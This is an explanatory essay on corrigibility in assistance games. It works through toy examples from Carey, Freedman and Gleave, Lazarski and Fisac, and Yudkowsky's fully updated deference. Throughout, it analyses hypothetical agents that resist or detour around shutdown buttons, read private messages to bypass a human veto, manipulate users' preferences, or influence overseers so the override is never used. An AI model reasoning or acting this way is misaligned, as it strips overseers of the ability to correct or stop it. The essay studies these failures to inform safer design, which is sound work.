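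The third assumption matters most for agents that are uncertain about their objective. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes an agent that treats reward as evidence about a utility function rather than as valuable in itself. A constraint based on the agent's beliefs then removes the incentive to wirehead without designers having to list forbidden actions. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) also considers an agent that judges plans by its current reward function. Cohen objects that this agent could still control the observations fed into that function, and that the proposed fix requires designers to supply an accurate model of the world.

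Cohen also thinks an agent would be too dogmatic to be very capable if it dismissed the proximal hypothesis without evidence. But an agent can know that the signal follows the camera and still count only the number on the box as success. The disagreement is over whether designers can define success independently of any signal. An assistance game assumes they can, since its shared reward depends on what the person wants and the robot never has to observe that reward.

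Two of the other exceptions suggest safeguards. With the numbers above, an agent that planned no more than 21 days ahead would gain nothing by testing. A pessimistic agent would not test even if it planned a thousand days ahead, because if the distal hypothesis is true, the test leaves it with 699.3 instead of 700. Cohen and Hutter give this argument in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). But many developers want agents that plan far ahead, and pessimism makes an agent less useful.

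Cohen's essay uses deliberately optimistic estimates and still puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 39% or more. Of the 61% chance of survival, 48 percentage points come from people stopping dangerous agents and only 10 from the argument's assumptions reliably failing. These estimates are personal judgements that don't follow from the argument's logic.

### Changing what the person wants

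An agent can influence what it learns about a person's preferences by changing them, even if it leaves the signal alone and learns the new preferences accurately. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant's training rewards her eventual satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up truly satisfied, although the outcome would have horrified her at the start.

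The basic assistance game excludes such cases by keeping the person's preferences constant. Carroll and colleagues let the preferences change over time, partly in response to the agent. In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob now values being shown them at −100, but as a believer he would value it at +100. The system's best policy depends on which preferences it uses to evaluate each step.

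| Preferences used | Bob starts as a non-believer | Bob starts as a believer |
|---|---|---|
| Those he has at the time | Always show them, if the system plans more than two steps ahead | Always show them |
| Those he had at the start | Never show them | Always show them |

Recommendation systems that maximise clicks resemble the first row, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Later gains soon outweigh the initial loss of 100. Systems that learn a person's preferences once and then optimise them can resemble the second row. They have no incentive to convert Bob, but they may hold him to views he would have outgrown. A therapy chatbot built this way might keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought because the patient endorsed them at the start.

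Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. Each either rewarded undesirable influence or was so cautious that the system couldn't act in many settings. We can't tell from the numbers alone which influence is acceptable. If the −100 and +100 described a child who dislikes piano lessons and later loves them, many people would approve of the influence. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help one another without having solved this problem.

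An agent could also be uncertain about which standard to use, but its decision would then depend largely on its prior. Suppose Bob starts as a non-believer who counts every showing as −100, including those after his conversion. Over *n* steps, converting him is worth 100(*n* − 2) by his preferences at the time of each showing and −100*n* by his original ones. An agent that gives each standard a probability of one half expects −100 from converting him, however far ahead it plans, so it doesn't convert him. If it gives 60% to his preferences at the time, it converts him whenever it plans more than six steps ahead. Asking Bob which standard to use doesn't settle the question, because his answer may depend on whether the agent has already converted him.

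## When the true objective is not among the agent's hypotheses

Even if Rob questions Alice fairly, her answers can only shift probability among the hypotheses Rob already has. Premise 1 assumes that one of them is correct. That assumption can fail through misspecification, an error in the agent's hypotheses, its prior or its model of how people behave. Typing a plus instead of a minus can cause such an error.

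### A sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* describes small games in which a programming error can give an agent the wrong formula for what a person values. In the simplest, the agent chooses between a safe option, worth 1 to the person, and a risky one, whose worth depends on a number θ. The person knows θ, but the agent knows only that it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The correct formula for the risky option is 2 − 52θ, which gives 2 or −50. In one agent in ten, a programming error has changed the formula to 2 + 52θ, so that agent thinks the risky option is worth 2 or 54. The person orders the agent to take one of the options, and the agent then decides for itself which to take, assuming that her orders are right at least 99% of the time.

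A correct agent learns θ from the order and obeys it, but the order is useless to a faulty agent because 2 and 54 are both greater than 1.

| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct agent | 45% of cases, result 2 | 45% of cases, result 1 |
| Faulty agent | 5% of cases, result 2 | 5% of cases, result −50 |

The bottom right cell lowers the expected result by 2.5, to −1.05. With no faulty agents, the expected result would be 1.5. Carey chose the numbers to make the expected result negative, and the same calculation gives a small positive result if the sign error affects fewer than about 6% of agents.

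A shutdown button doesn't stop the faulty agent. Suppose that once the agent has started on the risky option, the person can order it to shut down, for a result of 0. The agent compares 0 with 2 or 54 and carries on. This is consistent with Theorem 1, because the faulty agent gives no probability to the action being harmful and so sees nothing to gain from the person's veto. Milli and colleagues' proof in favour of acting on an average estimate doesn't apply here, because it requires the robot's probabilities to be correct.

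### Attempts to repair the button

Carey then tried the usual fixes. The table gives the expected result when the person always orders the safe option and then orders a shutdown if the agent starts on the risky one. It ignores the person's rare mistakes.

| Version of the game | What the faulty agent does | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent decides whether to obey a shutdown order | Ignores the order | −1.5 |
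| The agent's code forces it to obey | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| The same, but a detour avoids the button | Takes the detour | −1.5 |
| The same, with 100 points for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does the correct agent | 0 |
| Compensation for shutting down, and the detour loses 0.01 | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| Compensation for shutting down, and the detour gains 0.01 | Takes the detour | −1.5 |

In the losing versions, the person could raise the result to −1.05 by using what she knows about θ, but no orders would make it positive.

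Forced obedience works as long as the agent can't get away from the shutdown button. If there is a detour, the faulty agent takes it because the person might order a shutdown by mistake. Even a tiny chance of such a mistake is enough, since the detour has no drawback. Rewarding shutdown with 100 points removes the reason for the detour, but then no agent does any work. In the last two versions, which use Carey's crude form of utility indifference, a difference of a hundredth of a point determines whether the person loses 50 points.

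Compensation makes an agent indifferent between shutting down and its best alternative wherever the button is available. If a designer told the agent to break these ties by obeying, it would defer in all those situations, and there would be little point in giving it judgement of its own.

Carey argues that a wrong prior or a wrong discount factor could do the same damage as a sign error. Any method can fail if somebody implements it badly, as one reply points out, but people want a shutdown button mainly for when something else has gone wrong, so a button that needs an error-free prior and reward function is a poor one. The objection persists in *The Veto Variable* (2026), which argues that an agent with a settled goal will count human override as a loss. The paper names uncertain agents as the strongest reply to its argument, but accepts that reply only for agents with well-founded uncertainty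 and a correct model of people.

### Why more evidence does not help

A hypothesis missing from the agent's list has a probability of zero, and Bayesian updating can't raise it, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. The faulty agent considers two hypotheses, and the risky option is best under both, so it treats an order to take the safe option as a mistake. Such a mistake is equally likely under either hypothesis, so the agent learns nothing from these orders, however many it receives.

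Giving the correct formula even a small probability would change this. Suppose the faulty agent gave it a probability of 1% and expected one order in 200 to be wrong. A single order to take the safe option would then raise the probability that the risky one is worth −50 from 0.5% to about 50%. In the game without a button, the agent would obey. Any probability above about 0.5% for the correct formula would have been enough to make it do so.

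Evidence can also make the agent more confident in a wrong hypothesis. Because the agent rescales its probabilities to add up to one, the hypothesis that explains the evidence least badly becomes more probable, even when all of them explain it badly. If an agent considers two hypotheses equally likely, and then receives an order that has a probability of 0.002 under the first and 0.001 under the second, it becomes 67% sure of the first.

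*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a robot arm. A person pushes the arm because she wants it to stay further from her body. The robot does not represent distance from people, but it tracks its height above the table, which the push happened to reduce, so it concludes that she wants it closer to the table. A robot like this can remain uncertain about her objective throughout, because it considers only which of its hypotheses is right and not whether they might all be wrong.

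### An agent that misreads people

An agent with the right hypotheses can still be impossible to correct if its model of the person is poor. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show this with a person and a robot who build a shape from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The person adds the third and the robot adds the fourth. The shape can be low, with both new blocks at the side, or tall, with one at the side and one on top, added in either order. Only the person knows which shape she wants. A correctly placed block scores 1 and a misplaced one scores −1.

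The robot assumes that she acts as if she were building alone, choosing at random among the placements that suit her shape. It initially gives the low shape probability *b*.

1. Someone who wants the low shape always puts her block at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape does so half the time.
2. If the robot sees a block at the side, its probability for the low shape becomes *b* / (*b* + (1 − *b*)/2), which simplifies to 2*b*/(1 + *b*).
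3. The robot then puts its own block at the side if this is more than one half, and on top if it is less. It is more than one half only if *b* is more than 1/3.
4. If she puts her block on top, the robot is certain that she wants the tall shape, and completes it with a block at the side.

So a robot that starts out more than two-thirds sure of the tall shape builds it wherever she places the block. At *b* = 1/4, for instance, a block at the side raises the probability of the low shape only to 0.4. Being more careful wouldn't help her, because the calculation already assumes that she never makes a mistake.

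Lazarski and Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling, and it appears whenever an action suits two goals. Suppose *k* actions are equally good for the true goal and *m* for its rival. If the robot initially gives the true goal probability *b*, that probability can rise no higher than *mb*/(*mb* + *k*(1 − *b*)). When exactly the same actions suit both goals, the robot learns nothing from watching.

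The example deliberately has no off switch and leaves the person only one move. Lazarski and Fisac also exclude odd moves, such as putting a block far away from the others. Such moves would typically make a robot lose confidence and do nothing. With more moves, the person could often supply more evidence, but many real tasks also give people only one chance to object before something is finished.

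### Reading actions as deliberate signals

The ceiling disappears if the robot assumes that the person chose her placement with the robot's reaction in mind. To work out what she would do, the robot imagines her facing a literal-minded robot, like the one above, that usually picks the better response but sometimes errs. With *b* = 1/4 and a moderate amount of error, the imagined robot follows a block at the side with another at the side about 40% of the time, and follows a block on top with another on top about 12% of the time. Her expected scores are then:

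| What she wants | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Low shape | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.20 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the tall shape now has a reason to put her block on top, although either placement would suit her if she were building alone. Only someone who wants the low shape would put a block at the side, so a block there makes the robot certain that she wants the low shape. Lazarski and Fisac show that this works for any starting probability between 0 and 1. No one loses points by signalling, since either shape can still earn the full 2 points.

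This method requires a person who reliably notices differences in how the robot will react, even when those differences are small. As the imagined robot becomes more accurate, both of its errors become rarer and the scores in each row get closer, until in the limit the placements score equally. The closer the scores are, the more exact she must be for her choice to remain a signal. The method also needs a different best signal for each goal, and it still assumes that her goal is on the robot's list.

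She may not be signalling at all. The next table gives the average score for each pairing when a quarter of people want the low shape.

| | Robot reads placements literally | Robot reads placements as signals |
|---|---|---|
| Person signals | 1.5 | 2 |
| Person acts as if alone | 1.5 | 1.25 |

The worst result occurs when the robot wrongly assumes that a person is signalling deliberately. Half the people who want the tall shape put their block at the side for no particular reason, but the robot takes this as a signal and builds the low one. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved that in any game where person and robot share a payoff, this mistake never turns out better than taking a signalling person literally. The result holds provided that the signalling person does at least as well with a literal robot as she would have done by acting alone.

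They also tested the assumption on data from sixty people moving through small grids of coloured tiles, some of them dangerous. Half of the participants knew that a learner would watch their route and then earn points for them. The robot had to guess which of eight reward functions was true. As expected, the signal-reading robot did badly with people who weren't teaching, but surprisingly it did no better than the literal robot with people who were. The teaching model fitted better than the literal model for only 70% of the would-be teachers. Simulating that mixture cut the signal-reading robot's accuracy to 90% and hardly affected the literal robot, so the mixture explained only part of the gap. A mixed model predicted people's routes much better but didn't improve the robot's guesses.

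Lazarski and Fisac reply that the signal-reading robot is more responsive to what people do, whether or not its model of them is accurate. The block task supports this. The literal robot has a higher average score with people who don't signal, but it never builds the low shape. The signal-reading robot builds it for everyone who wants it, and anyone who wants the tall shape can get it by putting her block on top. A designer who cares most about people being able to correct the robot could reasonably accept the lower average score.

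### How easily the off-switch result breaks

In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave changed three rules of the off-switch game, one at a time. The original game lasts one round, the person is rational, and the agent incurs no penalty for asking.

Suppose instead that the game lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two actions, one worth −1 and one worth 1. It proposes the bad one, and the person tells it to shut down. The robot learns that this action is bad, but with 99 rounds left it does better by staying on and proposing the other. It has treated the order to shut down as a rejection of only one action. Freedman and Gleave fix this by giving the person a third answer, "wait". If she tells the robot to shut down when she could have told it to wait, it can infer that nothing else is worth doing.

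Over many rounds, the human has to judge long plans and will make more mistakes, such as stopping a good plan one time in ten. A robot that knows this may disregard her. Freedman and Gleave suggest that she approve only plans that consult her before each small step, since such plans are easy to recognise. A commenter objected that small steps aren't always easy to judge, because nobody could say whether it was safe to send a particular bit over an internet connection. Constant consultation also takes up her time, and a robot that takes this into account will skip some questions. Freedman and Gleave partly welcome this, because a household robot that asked permission before touching each cushion would be useless.

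They were somewhat reassured by how their robots failed. Most of the robots waited or did something cautious, and were unlikely to carry out the plan the person had rejected. I would not expect that to hold under misspecification, because Carey's faulty agent carries out exactly that plan. The same commenter thought misspecification was the greater danger, since a robot that knows exactly how a person errs can allow for those errors. Gleave gives the example of an AI that is convinced its user loves vanilla ice cream. When the user asks for chocolate, the AI concludes that the user is reluctant to admit to plain tastes.

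### Longer lists of hypotheses

The obvious remedy is to give the agent more hypotheses. The 1% in the sign-error example shows how much this can help. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, having too many features also did less harm than having too few.

Designers don't have to list every possible objective in advance. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) have a language model add to the list during a conversation. A shopper might first ask for cake ingredients, then specify a vanilla cake for twelve, and later add that it must contain no dairy. After each exchange, the language model proposes new sets of goals and removes unlikely ones. In one version, it also compares the sets in pairs, and the method uses the results to estimate a score for each set and the uncertainty of that score. Ma and colleagues don't claim that the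 method is optimal or converges, and a goal still has no probability if the shopper doesn't mention it and the language model doesn't propose it.

Carey objects that no agent can reason over every possible world and every possible set of values. Designers have to take shortcuts, and those shortcuts would also have to be free of bugs. A longer list of hypotheses can also leave the agent more uncertain than is useful.

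*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the more basic difficulty that the agent in an assistance game assumes a person has a utility function and is uncertain only about which one. If no single function describes Alice's choices between comfort and price, the agent won't find a correct one by considering more functions.

### Noticing that nothing fits

An agent might instead check whether any of its hypotheses explains what people do. For the robot arm, Bobu and colleagues compare the effort of a push with the least effort that would have had the same effect on the things the robot knows about. Someone who wants the arm nearer the table will push it more or less straight down. If she pushes mostly sideways, she probably wants something else. Their score for a push is

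*k* / (2(*u*² − *u*\*²)),

where *u* is the actual effort, *u*\* is the least effort needed, and *k* is the number of joints she can act on. With seven joints and a least effort of 1, an effort of 1.1 scores about 17 and an effort of 5 scores about 0.15. The lower the score, the less the robot changes its estimate of what she wants.

Twelve people pushed a robot arm to correct it as it carried a cup. Bobu and colleagues then calculated what the corrections would have scored if the robot had known about only some of the things people were correcting. Corrections about things the robot knew about scored significantly higher than the others, which scored close to zero. Low scores protect the robot from learning the wrong lesson, but the robot still doesn't know what the person wanted. Carey's faulty agent lost 50 because it also ignored a correction that made no sense to it.

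In Milli and colleagues' trial period, the robot draws the safer conclusion and keeps obeying. That check relies on how readily a robot using maximum likelihood obeys a first order. Milli and colleagues knew of no equally simple test for the theoretically best robot.

Carey also found an error that the check would miss. Suppose a robot gives a good action and a bad one the same label. Whenever the person orders the good one, the robot records an order it would have predicted, so its model passes the trial perfectly. Afterwards, it performs the bad action every time. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will permanently ignore shutdown orders.

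### A small override that someone can verify

Since no check catches every error, Carey prefers a shutdown mechanism that depends on as little as possible. A small, simple module would watch for shutdown commands and override everything else, and ideally its designers could prove its code correct. The rest of the agent must have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and should have a slight incentive to keep it. This must all hold even if the reward function, the prior or the list of actions is wrong. Carey considers such a system feasible but doesn't design one.

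The weak point is the agent's incentives. In the version with the detour, the override worked perfectly, but the faulty agent never went near it. Verifying the module doesn't verify the much larger system around it, where the error is likely to be.

Nayebi's ranked utilities are one way to provide the missing incentive, and they can tolerate some error. In the one-step game, the guaranteed limit on violations rises in proportion to the largest error in the agent's learned utility and falls as the designer widens the margins between priorities. A sign error is large. In Carey's game, it turns −50 into 54, an error of 104 points, so the margins would have to be very wide for the guarantee to be useful.

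A working override may also not be enough to keep people safe. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, note that switching off a system that is driving a car or flying an aircraft could be dangerous, so such a system must be able to hand over control. They also warn that a procedure that reliably powers down today's simpler systems could fail against one that had already started running copies of itself.

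## When the agent has learned all it can

People would depend less on an override if the agent itself wanted to stop whenever they had good reason to stop it. Uncertainty about the objective can give an agent that motive, but the agent becomes less uncertain as it learns. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) called this the problem of fully updated deference. A fully updated agent has learned all it can about the objective from obtainable evidence, so it no longer expects to learn anything by deferring.

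The problem tests premise 2 of the off-switch argument, that the agent is still unsure whether its action is good, and premise 6, that the person's decision is its only source of evidence.

### A sixth option

In Yudkowsky's example on Arbital, an agent has three equally likely hypotheses about the true objective, *U*₁, *U*₂ and *U*₃. No outcome does well on all three. The agent believes that people know which one is right and would pursue it fairly well on their own. It starts to favour *U*₁ and acts on it, then sees its programmers heading for the shutdown button. It concludes that *U*₁ is wrong, which leaves *U*₂ and *U*₃ with a probability of one half each.

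The table gives its options, with illustrative scores. On either hypothesis, 1 is the best result the agent could achieve and 0 is worthless.

| Agent's option | If *U*₂ is true | If *U*₃ is true | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go on pursuing *U*₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pursue *U*₂ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Pursue *U*₃ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Compromise between *U*₂ and *U*₃ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shut down and leave the rest to people | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
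| Stay on, learn which is true, then pursue it | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

If the agent had only the first five options, it would shut down. People are less capable than the agent in this example, but they would work on the right objective, while the agent has to guess or compromise. With more hypotheses, the agent would shut down even if people were less capable than they are here. If ten equally likely hypotheses conflicted completely, a guess would be worth only 0.1, so the agent would shut down if people could achieve more than that.

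A good compromise between the possible objectives gives the agent a reason not to shut down. Suppose the objective is to fill the universe with either paperclips or staples, and the agent is unsure which. Filling half of the universe with each would probably score better on average than anything people would do if left alone, so the agent would not shut down.

With the sixth option, the agent's choice in the table changes to resisting shutdown. It still expects a score of 0.95 after losing 0.05 by avoiding the shutdown and gathering evidence. The value of information gives this agent a reason to stay on, just as it gave Rob a reason to ask Alice about the hotel.

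The off-switch game leaves this option out, a limitation that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged. Suppose Rob could read Alice's private messages and learn for certain whether she wants the hotel. In the first hotel case, this would be worth 18 to Rob, the same as deferring to a rational Alice. But if one in twenty of her answers were wrong, deferring would be worth only 16.7, and Rob would do better to read her messages and bypass her veto. Yudkowsky's agent has a further reason to resist, because shutting down would leave the work to people who do it less well, whereas Rob makes the booking itself once Alice approves.

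### Why it would resist before learning anything

The argument has six steps.

1. The agent maximises the expected value of the true objective, as its prior and its learning rule define it.
2. People's behaviour is evidence about the true objective. Otherwise the agent would not expect them to do well after a shutdown.
3. The agent can gather this evidence while avoiding shutdown, for example by watching people.
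4. Once it has the evidence, it expects to serve the objective better than people would.
5. It then has nothing to gain from deferring. If some doubt remains that no evidence can remove, the agent averages over it and acts like an agent with a fixed objective.
6. An agent that foresees this will resist shutdown now, because being switched off today would prevent it from learning and then acting on what it had learned.

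*Updated deference* supports the last step by assuming that Bayesian agents do not change their beliefs in a direction they could have predicted, that sufficiently advanced agents are at least as good as people at making such predictions, and that their behaviour will look to us as if they had consistent probabilities and utilities. So if people can predict that an agent will end up wanting to run things without interference, the agent can predict it too, and will act accordingly from the start.

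The agent may start resisting shutdown long before it learns whether *U*₂ or *U*₃ is true, because staying on scores 0.95 against 0.7 in either case. Yudkowsky concludes that such an agent will be exactly as corrigible as one given its final objective at the outset. That seems too strong as a claim about all its behaviour. Until the agent learns which hypothesis is true, it still has reason to ask questions and put off irreversible steps, because a mistake would be bad under one hypothesis or the other.

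Step 4 is also open to dispute. A reader commenting on the copied article points out that after a shutdown, people would probably have help from other AI systems, perhaps including a repaired version of the same agent. If the agent expected them to reach 0.97 with that help, it would shut down willingly. But it would first have to trust its replacement, and an agent is likely to give a low rating to a replacement whose objective differs from its own.

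### Hiding the evidence

A designer might try to block step 3 by making the agent believe it can't learn the objective through observation. Yudkowsky argues that this also removes the agent's reason to shut down. The agent agreed to shut down because it expected people to do well under whichever hypothesis about the objective was true. There are three ways to reconcile people's behaviour with an objective that the agent can't observe.

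| What the agent believes about people | What it can learn by watching | Why it would not shut down |
|---|---|---|
| They would do different things depending on which hypothesis is true | Which hypothesis is true | It can learn the objective and pursue it more effectively |
| They would do the same thing in either case, and it would score 0.7 on both hypotheses | Nothing | It can probably find something that scores still better on both |
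| Their behaviour has nothing to do with the true objective | Nothing | It has no reason to expect them to do better than its own compromise |

The argument does not cover the case where people reveal what they want only by acting freely after the agent has gone. The agent could not then learn the objective by staying on and watching. But designers would have to make this true or deceive the agent, and a capable agent might find other evidence of the objective in what people have already written and done.

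### An agent that expects to be wrong

People want to be able to stop an agent because they suspect that its learning could lead it to the wrong objective. Yudkowsky would like the agent to share this suspicion. An agent with ordinary uncertainty about its objective doesn't share it, because the agent treats an attempted shutdown as one more piece of evidence, updates on it, and trusts the result.

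With only two hypotheses left, *U*₂ and *U*₃, the agent in the example can never expect its best guess to be worse than a coin toss. If it expected its final choice to be wrong 80% of the time, it would choose the other one and expect to be right 80% of the time.

Yudkowsky compares the reasoning a corrigible agent needs to a puzzle in decision theory called Death in Damascus. A man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death, an excellent predictor, will be waiting in one of the two cities and has told him that whichever he chooses will be the wrong one. The man can't escape by reversing his decision, because Death has predicted that too. Similarly, if people tried to stop a corrigible agent, it would take this to mean that its conclusion about the objective was wrong and that any revised conclusion would also be wrong. Unlike the man, the agent would have a safe third choice, shutting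 down.

So far this is only an analogy. Some nonstandard decision theories can represent the puzzle well, but Yudkowsky did not know whether any of them would yield reasoning suitable for an agent. The agent would also have to hold the belief only when people try to intervene, because an agent that held it all the time would never do any work.

Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes the desired attitude as something like humility or philosophical uncertainty. The agent would allow that its formula for learning from its programmers might itself be wrong, and would let them correct its behaviour directly. A sufficiently advanced agent that trusted its formula might instead take its programmers apart to learn everything about them, update on what it found, and carry on. Yudkowsky hoped that corrigibility might have a simple core that even aliens would recognise, but he would not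 rely on that core alone. It would be hard to test whether an agent that had learned this attitude would keep it as it became more intelligent, so designers should also build in specific safeguards such as a reliable suspend button.

Nobody has found that core. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that workshops with several mathematicians produced no really good idea. It adds that the problem has had far less attention than string theory, and says that, in retrospect, the shutdown problem should have been named something like the "preference-learning problem". Pressing the button gives the agent one more yes-or-no answer about what people want, and an agent that already knows what it will end up learning can ignore it.

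### Russell's reply

Scott Alexander's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the problem with the example of an AI that is certain the universe should be full of paperclips in people's favourite colour, but unsure of the colour. It is willing to learn from people, but only about the colour. When people try to switch it off, they point out that they would use plenty of their favourite colour themselves. The AI asks what the colour is, learns that it is red, kills everyone and makes red paperclips.

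In a short exchange with Yudkowsky that Alexander also published, Russell objected that such an AI must have started with a prior that gave no probability to anything except paperclips in a few colours. On this view, the example shows the danger of a bad prior and adds little to the familiar point that an agent with a fixed objective has an incentive to keep people from switching it off. Even a prior that left out the exact objective might include one that was close enough. If pursuing that objective gave people 99.9% of the value they could have had, they would probably still do far better than they would on their own.

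Yudkowsky replied that any learning rule anyone knows how to state would settle on an average objective far from human values. The agent also stops looking for evidence before it is certain, once looking further would lower its expected score. For example, suppose the agent is 80% sure of *U*₂, so that pursuing it has an expected score of 0.8. If learning the truth first lowered its score by 0.25, its expected score would be 0.75. The agent would therefore act while still 20% unsure, and would still prefer acting to a shutdown that scores 0.7.

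Russell also argued that staying on to observe is itself an action, so an agent that isn't sure people will allow it should let them decide. The numbers partly support this. Suppose the agent thinks that staying on against people's wishes might do serious harm, for a score of −1 instead of 0.95. It would then accept shutdown if it put the chance of that harm above about 13%, or above a little over 2% if the harm would score −10. An agent that took seriously the possibility that people mind being defied would often give way, much as Thorstad expects. But this requires the agent to include such harms among its hypotheses, which the agent in the table doesn't do.

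Alexander didn't side with either Russell or Yudkowsky, but he thought their disagreement depended mainly on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of what people want that couldn't be corrected. Russell's replies would make sense if this couldn't happen, and Yudkowsky's would if it could.

### The right objective and the wrong one

If the agent has learned the right objective, its refusal to shut down may be harmless or even helpful. Yudkowsky accepts that a perfect learning rule would produce what he calls an aligned sovereign, an AI good enough that people would never need to stop it. Such an AI still wouldn't be corrigible, so if its designers had left out a line of code, it would not let them add it.

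Even an agent with the right objective might disagree with people about the facts. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a person and an AI system with the same tastes may choose differently because they hold different beliefs. The person might therefore want to stop the agent from doing something she would want if she had its information. Such an agent could get its way without harming anyone. *The Veto Variable* argues that an agent with a settled and benevolent goal can still gain by making an override less likely, for instance by influencing the people who could stop it so that they keep the formal right to do so but never use it.

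If the agent has settled on the wrong objective, its ability to learn does not protect people. *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?* explains this by separating knowledge of people's values from the rule that makes the agent pursue them. Even a permanently misaligned agent would want to learn what people value, if only to deceive them. The hard part is to write a rule that reliably picks out human values as the objective from everything the agent knows. Aliens would use the same laws of probability but would want a rule that picks out their own values. Once the agent has its rule, it has the same reason to protect it that an agent with a fixed objective has to protect that objective.

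Carey's sign error is a small example of a wrong rule. According to a comment on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, assistance games offer a single level of corrigibility, because people can correct the agent's beliefs about its objective but not the method it uses to form them.

Russell objects that moving the problem up a level still counts as progress. Guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number is hopeless, but people can write an algorithm for finding square roots and prove that it works. Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning human values is almost certainly much simpler than a full description of them. But an engineer can check a square root by squaring it, and nobody has an equally easy test for whether an agent has learned the right values.

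Suppose the agent's designers think its learning rule has a 90% chance of leading to the right objective. As before, the agent scores 0.95 with the right objective, and people would score 0.7 without the agent. The table compares an agent that nobody can stop with one that people can stop in time if its objective is wrong.

| Score if the agent pursues a wrong objective | Nobody can stop it | People can stop it in time |
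|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.855 | 0.925 |
| −10 | −0.145 | 0.925 |

The designers have a clear reason to want an off switch, and a much stronger one if a wrong objective would be disastrous. The agent doesn't share this reason, because it measures success by whatever objective its own rule produces, and so expects 0.95 whether or not the rule is right.

### Whether deference should last for ever

Some defenders of the uncertain agent reply that Yudkowsky is asking for the impossible, because no rational learner will let people keep changing its mind without eventually concluding that they are confused or lying. If an agent understands people's values as well as they do, it can reasonably treat their instructions as information rather than commands. On this view, people need an agent that responds to good reasons, and a good Bayesian always will, because enough contrary evidence can overturn any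 belief short of certainty. If the sun failed to rise a few times, people would quickly revise their lifelong belief that it always rises. Likewise, an agent that saw an event it considered one-in-a-billion should suspect that it had missed a hypothesis.

This describes a sensible scientist well, but it assumes that an attempted shutdown would surprise the agent that much. Suppose the agent is 99.99% sure that its objective is right, and expects people to try to stop it 1% of the time if it is right and always if it is wrong. One attempt then lowers its confidence only to about 99%. More attempts add little if the agent attributes them all to the same misunderstanding. The agent also needs some way to look for new hypotheses, since updating only changes its confidence in the ones it already has.

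Lasting deference also has a drawback, because people would sometimes stop an agent that was doing well. Suppose such mistakes would reduce the score of an agent with the right objective from 0.95 to 0.92. If a wrong objective would score 0, designers would still want the agent to defer unless they were more than about 96% sure of its learning rule. If a wrong objective would score −10, they would have to be more than 99.7% sure. Permanent deference is therefore hard to justify in principle, but people would need very good evidence before giving it up. They would also want to make that decision themselves, whereas an uncertain agent stops deferring when it finds its own evidence sufficient.

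### What would make deference last longer

The agent would still have something to learn if a person's preferences changed over time. Suppose Rob knows that Alice would value a hotel booking at 30, but each year there is a 10% chance that her taste reverses, from 30 to −20 or back again. If Rob hears nothing more, then after one year deferring to her is worth 2 more than booking without asking, and after five years it is worth 6.7 more. This gives Rob a reason to defer only if its objective is to satisfy her current preferences, and it might then have an incentive to influence how they change. Rob could also detect the change by watching her, and then it would not need to give her a veto.

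A person may have evidence that the agent can't get elsewhere. Parents know far more than a small child, but they stop what they're doing when the child cries in pain, because the child knows something they don't. An agent could remain responsive to people for the same reason, even after it had surpassed them in most other respects. It has more reason to do so if Alice hasn't made up her mind about the hotel, because her messages can't reveal a decision she hasn't made.

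An agent that needs people's answers may still not let them stop it. It might question them at length and then overrule them, just as parents may go ahead with a vaccination while their child cries. Yudkowsky expects an advanced agent to extract what it needs to know and then do as it thinks best. The agent's need for evidence would preserve people's veto only if the sole way to get that evidence was to let them freely decide whether to stop it.

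An agent will also defer for longer if bypassing people is difficult. Suppose that in Yudkowsky's example the agent's evidence might lead it to the wrong hypothesis, and that acting on that hypothesis is worth 0. The agent will then resist shutdown only if its chance of being right, minus what it loses by resisting, is more than 0.7.

| Loss from avoiding shutdown and learning without permission | How accurate the evidence must be before the agent resists |
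|---|---|
| 0.05 | More than 75% |
| 0.15 | More than 85% |
| 0.25 | More than 95% |
| 0.30 or more | It never resists |

Designers could increase what the agent loses by resisting shutdown if they restrict what it can observe without permission, or make the shutdown mechanism hard to evade. They should avoid making it harder to ask people questions, because an agent that finds all evidence hard to get may stop learning early and act on a poor guess. A more capable agent would probably lose less by resisting, so designers would have to keep strengthening these barriers.

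They could instead give the agent a more pessimistic prior. A comment on Arbital suggests assigning a high probability to objectives that score only a small range of outcomes well and everything else at minus a billion. The agent might then take only small steps. As the comment notes, though, this would last only until the agent was more certain of its objective, and an agent this cautious would do little useful work in the meantime.

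In the discussion of *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, one reply proposes keeping the agent uncertain among several models of how people behave, or using a learning method that doesn't depend on such a model. Uncertainty among models would make the agent slower to dismiss a shutdown order as a mistake. But that uncertainty would also shrink if the agent learned which model was right by the usual Bayesian method. The second proposal might avoid this problem, but it is so far only a direction for research.

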